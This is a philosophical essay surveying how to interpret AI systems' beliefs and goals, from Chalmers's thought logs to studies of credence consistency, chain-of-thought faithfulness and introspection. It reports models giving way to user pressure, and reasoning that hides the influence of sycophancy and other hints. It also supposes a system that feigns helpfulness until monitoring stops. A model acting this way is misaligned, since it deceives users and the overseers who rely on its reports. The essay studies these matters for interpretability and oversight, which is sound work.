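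A complete log might never end, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes, dispositionally, *p or q* for every *q*. If the program believes that its queen is on d8, it arguably also believes that its queen is on d8 or it is raining in Oslo. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting users search for attitudes of a chosen kind. Each option could miss something. A log of occurrent attitudes would leave out a stored belief about how to switch off an alarm until the system used it. Ranking by significance requires a scale, and a user who searches for goals about weapons won't find one about bribery.

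The entries in a log could take the same form as Lewis's lists of Karl's attitudes. Chalmers adds that some AI systems may have attitudes to propositions that no human sentence expresses, so the log might need new notation.

He also proposes two extensions. *Reason logging* would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. In the chess log, it would link the goal of moving the queen to the goal of winning and the judgment about f8. *Mechanism logging* would add the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude. That could matter if, for example, two networks both judge that the bridge or the tunnel is closed. One represents each closure separately and combines them. The other relies on long queues on the ring road, which it has learned go with either closure. Their thought logs contain the same entry, but if the tunnel reopens and the queues remain, only the first network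 is likely to change its judgment correctly.

### Why computational facts might be enough

All this assumes that an interpreter can ignore the physics without losing anything relevant to belief and desire. Chalmers defended a similar assumption in *On Implementing a Computation* (1994) and *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011). On his account, a physical system implements a computation if we can sort its physical states into types and match those types with the states of the computation, so that the physical states cause one another in the pattern the computation specifies. The match must also hold for what the system would have done from other starting states.

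That last condition is part of his answer to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that even a rock implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that steps from one state to another. An interpreter can label the rock's successive physical states over the next few minutes with the successive states of any such machine. Chalmers objected that the labels describe only what the rock does, not what it would have done if the machine had started differently. He also required the states of a complex computation to have parts, each matching a separate part of the physical system.

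Implementing a computation guarantees a certain causal organisation, but it guarantees a mind only if minds depend on causal organisation alone. Chalmers calls a property *organizationally invariant* if any two systems with the same pattern of causal interaction among their parts must share it. Digestion is not invariant, because chips could copy the causal organisation of a stomach without breaking down any food. Chalmers argues that mental properties are invariant, except those that depend partly on the outside world. Knowledge is one exception, because nobody can know something false. Lewis's theory of causal roles leads to a similar conclusion for belief.

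A critic can accept this account of implementation and still deny that minds are invariant. John Searle compared a computer simulation of a mind to a simulation of a storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. In his view, a program only manipulates symbols according to their shape, and this doesn't give them meaning. Chalmers can reply that a storm has to involve water, whereas a state is a belief because of how it responds to evidence and guides action. That reply won't persuade anyone who thinks belief also requires consciousness or a living body.

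A narrower doubt is whether the chips that run a neural network have the same causal organisation as the network. A processor uses the same circuits for one layer after another, so no piece of hardware corresponds permanently to a particular unit. The answer therefore depends on whether the numbers in the processor's memory count as parts. A good reason to count them is that they affect one another as the network's description implies. If a researcher changes one stored activation, later activations change in the way determined by the weights.

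### From computation to content

Even if the computational facts determine a system's attitudes, the interpreter needs principles for deriving the attitudes from those facts. A *psychosemantic theory* is meant to provide these principles by explaining what makes an internal state mean what it does. With a complete theory and complete computational facts, she could in principle produce the whole log. Nobody has a complete theory, but Chalmers finds that many of the partial ones rely on information, use or both.

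According to information principles, a state represents foxes if it correlates with foxes under the relevant conditions. According to use principles, it represents foxes if it causes later processing and behaviour directed at foxes.

Theories that appeal to information disagree about which conditions are relevant. Suppose engineers train a camera system on a farm, where one internal state becomes active whenever a fox approaches the henhouse. That state makes the system shut the door. The engineers then install the system in a suburb with no foxes, where small ginger dogs activate the same state.

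*Informational* theories, such as Fred Dretske's, rely more on correlations in the current environment, so they tend to imply that the state now represents ginger dogs. *Teleological* theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, rely on the environment in which the state evolved or the system learned, so they imply that the state still represents foxes and that the system mistakes every dog for a fox. *Causal* theories, such as Jerry Fodor's, hold that a state represents whatever normally causes it, so the answer depends on whether conditions in the suburb count as normal. How the system uses the state supports the teleological answer, since shutting a henhouse door makes more sense as a response to a fox than to a dog.

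The camera example also shows why Chalmers needs history and environment on his list. The weights are the same in the suburb as on the farm, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the system is mistaken about the dogs.

Information is less helpful with abstract ideas such as addition, which a camera can't detect. *Inferential* theories are a kind of use theory that focuses on how a state leads to other states. For example, a state might represent addition because it takes the system from representations of 7 and 5 to a representation of 12. But a state's use often fits several interpretations, as it did with addition and quaddition. Chalmers notes that theorists increasingly combine information and use, and his own theory relies on something like information for perception and inferential role for thought.

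For desires, he mentions a version of Lewis's Rationalization principle: a system desires *p*, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring about *p* if its beliefs were true. He expects AI systems with beliefs and desires to obey some version of this, because it is plausibly part of what belief and desire are. He is more cautious about other principles of human psychology, which may not apply to AI. He therefore has no substitute for Lewis's principles of humanity, but information may partly make up for this. In the umbrella example, Karl's behaviour fitted a credence in rain of either 0.2 or 0.5. If an AI system in his position had an internal state that matched how often rain had followed similar mornings, and its value was 0.2, the interpreter would have a reason to attribute the lower credence.

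### Content that depends on the environment

In 1975, Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and oceans is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. When someone on Earth thinks that there is water in the ocean, her belief is about H₂O. Her double on Twin Earth has a belief about XYZ, even if the two are alike inside in every way that matters. *Externalism* is the view that content depends partly on the environment, and according to Chalmers the most popular psychosemantic theories accept it. Developers on the two planets could train language models on identical text and get identical weights, so nothing inside either model would show which liquid its beliefs were about.

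Chalmers's simplest reply is to give the interpreter facts about the environment, although she may not know in advance which ones she needs. She could also restrict herself to *narrow content*, which depends only on the system's internal states. Lewis did this when he gave the same interpretation of Pierre whether "Londres" referred to London or Bristol. As a compromise, Chalmers suggests using facts about the environment where they are available and descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This would be enough for many purposes. For example, an interpreter who finds that a system plans to contaminate the clear liquid in the local reservoir doesn't need to know the liquid's chemical formula.

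The phrase "around here" works less well for a system that has no location or senses. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) uses the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can check by looking, but a simple chatbot can't. A better description for the chatbot might be "the liquid that the people who wrote my training text called 'water'".

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can borrow reference from human speakers in this way. Steffen Koch argues that the names in its output refer through chains of communication that run through the training text back to the people who used those names. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the model's words connect to such chains, but holds that they can still be true or false because of the intentions behind the system's design. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of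 Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that a language model can't plausibly have the right ones. They reject an externalist reply that appeals to deference.

Their argument concerns the meaning of a model's output, which need not match the content of its internal states. It also depends on a claim about the model's intentions. Intentions are among the attitudes an interpreter is trying to discover, so she can't assume from the start that the model has none.

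### Which algorithm a network runs

In one sense, developers know exactly which algorithm a network runs, since they wrote the code for its additions and multiplications. But an interpreter usually wants to find a simpler algorithm that this arithmetic implements, and there may be more than one.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on, and then see whether either holds.

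The researchers looked for circuits, parts of the network that could reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000. The researchers then started with two candidate algorithms, looked for each in the network's activations, and found 159 ways to locate one or the other. In every case, changing the activations affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm would.

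When the researchers increased the width of the networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but they found no significant further reduction beyond four tasks. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one interpretation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

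In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about *causal abstraction*. On this approach, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates its activations into the algorithm's steps, so that interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects. The researchers showed that if the map can be as complicated as we like and a few other assumptions hold, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task. One assumption is that no layer loses information about the input.

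They also tried this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose between them. With a sufficiently complex map, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to models that couldn't do the task because their weights were still random. When they allowed only linear maps, which here can rotate or reflect the activation space but not bend it, the match was nearly perfect only after full training.

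The result is similar to Putnam's argument about the rock, but requiring a match under other conditions doesn't rule out these maps, because they already match the effects of swapping in activations from other inputs. A complicated map can in effect do the task itself, so a successful match doesn't show that the network does it. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

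Allowing only linear maps removes the trivial matches, but this restriction needs a justification. There is also evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly. Lewis faced a similar choice between green and grue, and ruled out grue because it is a less natural property. An interpreter of a network needs a comparable reason to count some maps as more natural than others.

This affects some entries in a thought log more than others. Both methods of computing XOR end with the judgment that exactly one input is on, so the final entry is the same, but the earlier entries differ. One log might include the judgment that at least one input is on, and the other that only the first is. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them help us to predict and control the system. That is reasonable if we only want to know what the network will do,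 but less satisfactory for reason logging, because the two logs contain different reasons for the same conclusion.

### Logs that depend on the interpreter

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk, raises a related objection to thought logging. Suppose, as Davidson thought, that a system's attitudes depend on how an ideal interpreter would make sense of it. If several incompatible interpretations satisfy every constraint, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and goals for a log to record. The log's entries will depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject this view of attitudes or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

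The objection is strongest when the interpreter has only behaviour. Chalmers also gives her internal states, history and environment, and information principles may rule out interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well. But they may not rule out all but one. The XOR networks had many interpretations even though the researchers could see everything inside them.

Some differences between logs are harmless, such as different choices of zero and unit for utility. Where logs conflict, we would follow Lewis's cautious approach by recording only what the best interpretations share.

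Whether such a log would be useful depends on where the interpretations differ. Suppose a system wants to help its users on one interpretation, but on another wants to seem helpful until its developers stop monitoring it. The two interpretations may match on every goal it has pursued today, such as booking a flight or correcting a spreadsheet. The cautious log would list those goals but omit the one the developers were looking for.

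### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers's generalized attitudes do not require a mind, so they avoid the objection that AI systems have no beliefs or desires to log because they have no minds. He thinks there is also a place for *mentalistic interpretability*, which would use facts about a system's internal workings to help decide whether it has genuine beliefs and desires. He expects part of that dispute to be verbal, because the word "belief" covers several related notions and a system may satisfy some of them but not others.

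Other philosophers treat this as a matter of degree or evidence. Shanahan thinks we need less caution about the word "belief" as developers add capabilities such as vision, web search and control of a robot. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our everyday practice of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives us some reason to think they have them, though further evidence could override that reason. It recommends more caution about consciousness, which is metaphysically more demanding.

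In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead defines a new term, *quasi-belief*, in a passage quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable, on an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes *p*. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. An interpretation must make sense of the system's behaviour and help to predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Interpretivists such as Dennett would say that this is all there is to belief, but Chalmers leaves that open. He accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of an apartment.

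Congdon thinks quasi-desires are too easy to attribute. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn people's remarks into questions, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about them. Chalmers has a partial answer, because he also requires the interpretation to predict behaviour. A desire to know more about someone would predict that ELIZA uses what that person told it an hour ago, which it mostly doesn't.

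In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that quasi-attitudes give hollow explanations and could lead an interpreter to miss complex states that have no human equivalent. DeVita proposes describing AI systems without psychological terms. A belief-like state, for example, would be a route from a query through stored information to an output, together with an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. But the interpreter would still have to work out which proposition the estimate is about.

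Like the view that belief is a pattern of behaviour, the definition of quasi-belief makes weights and activations relevant only as evidence of what a system would do. Generalized attitudes could depend directly on a system's internal workings, but Chalmers admits that defining exactly when a system has one will take some work.

### Which entity has the attitudes

The interpreter also has to decide whose attitudes she is logging. Congdon sets out several candidates that Chalmers considers. One is the model, such as GPT-4o, but a model's weights do nothing until hardware runs them. Another is the particular piece of hardware running them, but it may serve many users at once, and one conversation may move between machines without the user noticing.

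A *virtual instance* avoids this problem because it is a running copy of the model that several machines can sustain in turn. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that Chalmers compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents while the customer shops, even though no single computer contains it. But a virtual instance is tied to one model, and a provider can switch models mid-conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to.

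Chalmers therefore chooses the *thread*, a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. One instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversation as its context, including the latest input and output. Something like memory connects the instances, which fits Chalmers's sympathy for psychological theories of personal identity. These theories hold that memories and other mental connections make someone the same person over time. He draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which some characters have one personality at work and another at home in the same body.

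Keeping a separate log for each thread prevents one kind of contradiction. Suppose one user tells a model that the key is in the chest, and another tells the same model that it is in the drawer. A single log for the model would contain two incompatible beliefs, while each thread's log would contain only one of them.

But a thread doesn't keep all its stored beliefs when the provider switches models. General knowledge is in the weights, so a thread moved to a model with more recent training data may have different beliefs about who governs France, though it will still remember where the key is.

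Congdon doubts that threads are as unified as this account suggests. In principle, a provider could switch between two models at every token and still get coherent text. A user can also tell a model to play a villain, and its quasi-beliefs seem to reverse at once. Congdon asks whether the user is then talking to someone new or to the same system playing a role. *The Artificial Self* argues that the boundaries of an AI's identity can be drawn coherently in several ways, including around the instance, the model or the persona.

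Keeling and Street (2026) consider whether beliefs could belong to *characters*, the person-like things that language models simulate. They discuss Jonathan Birch's argument that characters are only projections in the user's mind, because several models may help simulate a single character. Chalmers's shopping cart example suggests a reply, since a cart is still real when it is spread over several computers.

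It is harder to decide how to interpret the villain. Suppose it says that all trains are evil, and the user then asks when the next one leaves for Leeds. If it gives the right time, the thread presumably believes what the timetable says, and may only be supposing that trains are evil for the sake of the story. An interpreter who treats the villain as a separate subject could count the claim that trains are evil as one of the villain's beliefs.

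## What input-output behaviour can show

Someone who uses a language model through a website sees only its input and output text. On views like Dennett's, that could be enough to establish what the model believes. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald apply one such view, *interpretationism*, to language models. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

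### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of situations, and are easy to work out. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to apply but predicts almost nothing, since we can tell when the apple has the desire only by seeing it fall. If we say that a woman wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, will stop wanting it after several cups, and may want it again tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

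Suppose a user tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model replies that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The model's weights and training data explain this reply completely, but we can't derive predictions from them by hand. We can predict the reply much more easily if we hypothesize that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such professors.

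One correct answer is weak evidence for a belief because a model can produce it in many ways without having the belief. A model may complete "The capital of France is" correctly because it has learned a common phrase, or solve a logic problem with a statistical shortcut that fails on other problems. A belief should affect the answers to other questions. If a model believes that Lu teaches at Harvard, it should say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. This holds even if the model made up the claim that Lu teaches there, so a false statement can be part of a pattern of answers that indicates a belief. But if its answers about Lu contradict one another badly enough, the hypothesis that it has beliefs about Lu stops being useful. If its answers on every subject were this inconsistent, interpretationists would say that it has no beliefs at all.

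They don't say exactly how much inconsistency is too much. People shiver and make slips of the tongue, and we explain these in other ways without doubting that people have beliefs. What matters is whether another explanation does better overall. Someone who chatted with ELIZA for an hour might have credited it with beliefs, but treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. (Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up a sensible reply to every possible conversation, is a harder case because it would make no such mistakes.)

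The main alternative Lederman and Mahowald consider is that a language model is like a library, which passes on what people have written but has no attitudes of its own. They argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the training text. New names are harder to explain this way, because a model that invents the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre can't have inherited that use of the name from anyone. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone, so Lederman and Mahowald count such cases as some evidence that models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that models have the intentions that meaning requires, could reply that the new name has no literal meaning.

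### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned the idea of a pattern into a statistical test. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief in something, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about it.

The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

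For each case, the researchers put 16 prompts to the model separately. In one, they asked for a probability, and in two, for a choice from five levels of likelihood. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these also specified the stakes, as a probability above which to act, as the relative severity of the two possible mistakes, or as a bet. The researchers matched the stakes across these three versions. For example, they paired an instruction to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 10% with a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1, which is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 10%. A model with a credence of 0.15 that a patient is ill should screen the patient and take the bet. It should do neither when the threshold is 20% and the matching bet wins only 4 points or loses 1.

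The researchers called the hidden degree of belief *z* and assumed that it affects each yes-or-no decision as follows:

log-odds of saying yes = a + b × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). a and b can differ between prompts, but b must be positive so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Together, a and b determine the model's threshold for acting and how sharply its behaviour changes there. If a is 4.4 and b is 2, the threshold is about 10%, and the model screens a patient for whom z is 0.15 about 72% of the time. If a is 22 and b is 10, the threshold is the same, but the model screens that patient 99% of the time. The stated probability fixes the scale of z, because the researchers assumed that it equals z on average.

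These restrictions matter because a single number can encode any behaviour if the rules for decoding it are complicated enough. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with complicated maps from activations to algorithms. Smolin and Wilder's predictions barely improved when they allowed more flexible rules or a second hidden number.

They estimated a, b and the other parameters from one set of cases and tested them on new cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success partly by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ranked two cases in which the model gave different answers to the same prompt. Guessing would score 0.5.

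The researchers set no pass mark. Results generally improved with capability across the nine models, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on concordance, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. Predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the parameters without one of the domains, one of the ways of specifying the stakes, or both.

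The weaker models' behaviour also tended to change with the wording. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision without one. They may misapply the odds or dislike risk, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. Terra came closest to following the stated stakes however the researchers presented them.

The experiment specifies the stakes, which avoids much of the difficulty in the umbrella example, where different credences and utilities led to the same choices. But every prompt told the model to reason before answering, so a model could write down a probability and compare it with the threshold. This might make its decisions look more orderly than they otherwise would. The probabilities still had to agree across separate runs, so a model that made up a new one each time would have failed the test.

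Smolin and Wilder also looked at whether z belongs to a model or to a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. This result fits Chalmers's proposal to attribute attitudes to threads, since two conversations on the same weights can reach different credences from the same evidence.

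### Giving way under pressure

None of those prompts challenged the model's answer. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs that a model would keep however hard someone argued against them. Wittgenstein thought that all of people's inquiries rely on certainties of this kind, such as the certainty that they have hands.

The researchers tried to get models to accept five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models in autumn 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026. In some conversations they appealed to friendship and trust. In others they argued that the model could not check its training data and so knew nothing, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised the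 way it argued. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment about the true one.

All eight of the 2025 models gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough to make them do so. The capital of Spain was the easiest fact to get them to abandon, and 2 + 2 = 4 was the hardest. The newer models varied more. In a supplement to an earlier version, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini gave way on all five claims, while GPT-5.2 did not give way once in 65 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not give way either. The researchers then pressed the resistant models with sceptical arguments about knowledge and criticism of their debating tactics, and report that all of them eventually gave way.

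These results don't measure how often a model gives way. The researchers held up to five conversations per model and claim, and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any of them, so one failure in five counted the same as five in five. This method is enough to show that a model doesn't always keep a claim, which is what they wanted to test. Their contrast between models and people is less secure, because they didn't put the same arguments to people.

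It is also unclear whether the models stopped believing the truth. GPT-5-mini wrote "For our purposes, The Earth is flat", which sounds more like a supposition than a belief. Gemini 3 Pro said that evolution was false, then took it back under further pressure and explained it had been trying to go along with the user's framework. GPT-4o described ships and sunsets on a flat Earth, but Sokol and colleagues accept that a model could do this while only supposing that the Earth is flat.

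The two studies are compatible, because Smolin and Wilder measured whether answers to separate prompts fit together, while Sokol and colleagues measured whether one answer survives an argument. A doctor might give consistent odds on every patient and still let a forceful colleague talk her out of them. If a model does lose a belief under pressure, it must have held that belief beforehand.

Combining the methods would better test what the pressure changes. After a model has agreed that the Earth is flat, a researcher could ask it in the same conversation to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago or to bet on what a satellite will photograph. If its answers still assume a round Earth, it probably only went along with the user. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* also proposes checking that a model does not defer more often, on average, when it is confident than when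 it is unsure.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Models make claims about themselves, for example about why they gave an answer or what they are thinking about. An interpreter of a language model can test Lewis's Manifestation principle, that beliefs normally show in speech, instead of assuming it.

Asking a model directly works fairly well for credences about the outside world. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, the answer to the single question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. But a model can answer that question by thinking about the patient, without examining itself, just as a person can usually tell whether she believes a shop is shut by considering whether it is. A model does need information about its own processing to explain why it gave an answer.

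Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers points out that in the best case this text could serve as a thought log, since it is already in sentences and sometimes states goals and probabilities. But it may leave out important attitudes or give the wrong reasons.

Researchers test this by planting a hint in the prompt, checking whether it influences the answer, and then seeing whether the written reasoning admits it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often reasoning models did so when a hint had influenced them, as judged by a Claude Sonnet model:

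| Type of hint | Answers influenced | Reasoning that admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, models acknowledged the hint's influence in about 70% of the influenced answers, but some models did far worse on particular hints. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged the influence of consistency hints only 13.9% of the time. Models were most likely to leave out the two kinds of hint that involve social pressure, consistency and sycophancy. The researchers had expected models to leave out subtle hints more often than obvious ones.

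Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still accurately describe other steps that affected the answer. But the omission matters for what Chalmers calls reason logging. If a model answers a chemistry question so as to agree with the user and then writes only about chemistry, a log copied from its reasoning won't show that it deferred to the user.

### Reports of planted states

When researchers give a model a hint, they know something about what caused its answer. They can control the cause more directly by adding a pattern to the model's activations and asking the model about it. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations when the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added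 this pattern to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed a thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the word correctly. This ruled out cases where the model inferred the thought from having already written about bread. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no added pattern, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought. Lindsey also found that adding the patterns did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no.

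Even successful reports contained details that he could not check. When he injected "constellations", the model also described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly. In one failure, he injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it didn't belong, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also added the "bread" pattern to the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on earlier activations as well as the text. But Lindsey had written the word himself, so an interpreter who trusted the second answer would attribute to the model an action it never took.

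Researchers also dispute what the models detect. In Lindsey's trials, a model could notice the injection just by registering that something was unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without the researchers altering its activations directly. Four models with public weights often reported an injection in these trials too, even though they had been told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

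One experiment, since re-examined, tested whether models can report on conflicts between their beliefs. A prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France was Rome rather than Paris. The model then had to predict a label, derived from its activations, for the relative strength of the two answers. In one version, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier that saw only the initial vectors for the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. The model could therefore have reached its score without access to the later activations that the labels described.

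Other work suggests that detecting an injection is more than a general tendency to say yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage mechanism: features in layers soon after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that normally produce the answer "no". The model uses largely separate mechanisms to name the concept. The injection therefore causes the report, but this doesn't settle whether the model represents the disturbance as a fact about itself. As Singh and colleagues point out, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded some limit could also be accurate.

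Models can also mistake the source of an injected concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that models processing both images and text sometimes report the concept as visible in the picture.

The Manifestation principle has just as much trouble when a model reports nothing. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma detected 10.8% of injected thoughts at one strength. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests from its activations raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The paper suggests that post-training had taught Gemma to deny having thoughts. But post-training also seems to make accurate reports possible, since the version of Gemma without it claimed to detect a thought about as often when none had been injected as when one had.

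*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a fainter signal. Researchers injected a concept while the model read earlier text, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, but it was easier to see in the model's intermediate layers. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted what they call a pain state. It changed the models' behaviour, and a probe could still find it at the point where the answer formed. Models could be trained to name the state without error, but untrained models reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than matched control states.

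Lindsey warns that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation, so these rates may not apply to beliefs it forms normally. The rates still show that a model's denial that it has a state is poor evidence that it lacks one, especially if its developers have trained how it talks about itself.

### Stable answers

Suppose a travel assistant tells every user that the coast road is open when it is closed. The assistant may be mistaken, it may be playing a part in a game set ten years ago, or its developers may have told it to repeat the tourist board's bulletins whatever other evidence it has.

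Further questions can often distinguish these possibilities. If the assistant sends an ambulance by the inland route, it probably believes the coast road is closed. If it gives a different answer when the game ends, it was playing a role. But an instruction to follow the bulletins could also cover ambulances and bets. Smolin and Wilder's method might then find a single number that predicts all the assistant's answers very well but reflects the tourist board's position.

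An interpretationist can reply that if the assistant would act in every possible situation as though the road were open, then it believes the road is open. This is harder to apply when nobody has tried some of those situations. For example, the assistant might stop following the instruction if it had to drive a car itself, and its behaviour so far would give no sign of that.

Stable true answers raise the same problem. Sokol and colleagues suspect that the newer models held out longer because they were trained to defend well-established claims, rather than because they had firmer beliefs. They acknowledge that conversations alone can't distinguish these explanations, and recommend looking inside the models as well.

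## What network structure and weights can show

Two systems could give the same answer to every question and still work in different ways. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. Each time a person types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as well as a person for an hour, but only because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

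Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. We can doubt that his machine has beliefs for the same reason. Suppose someone tells it that the key is in the chest, and it then correctly answers where the key is, what to open and whether to search the drawer. Each answer comes from a separate entry in the list, so if a fault changed one entry, the other answers would stay the same. In a person, one belief influences all three answers, so changing that belief would normally change all three.

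People who think belief is a pattern of behaviour can accept that a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation has beliefs, or object that nobody could build it. If a user chooses from only 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible conversations after 30 turns, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights holds about 10¹² bits, so it can't have a separate entry for every conversation, although it could have memorised the answers to some common questions.

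In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that models combine very different kinds of mechanism, from memorised fragments of text to compact circuits that apply a general rule. Sometimes one kind replaces another during training. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly starts to get new examples right. Its internal structure typically becomes simpler as this happens. Its answers to the training examples stay the same, so an interpreter who saw only those answers would miss the change.

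### Limits set by the architecture

A transformer's structure limits how it can hold attitudes, whatever its weights are. It keeps what it learns during a conversation in its context, not its weights, so it loses that information when the conversation ends. A plan that lasts from one conversation to the next must be stored either in the weights or in saved notes or files that the model can read later.

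The structure also limits how much computation a model can do for each token. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, has 28 layers, and every token passes through all 28 whether the question is easy or hard. A longer context gives each attention block more positions to draw on but doesn't add layers.

Information also moves only upward through these layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer with equations in which each attention block reads from the layer below it. A result that first appears in layer 20 can therefore reach layer 21 at a later position, but not layer 5. The early layers can use that result only after the model writes a token that expresses it, because each new token is processed from the first layer up.

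If a problem takes 40 steps of reasoning, each of which depends on the one before and needs at least one layer, GPT-J can't work through all of them before writing its first token. If it gives the right answer immediately, it has memorised the answer, found a shortcut or guessed. To work through every step, it has to write down some intermediate results. This is one reason to read a model's written reasoning, even though that reasoning can leave out important influences.

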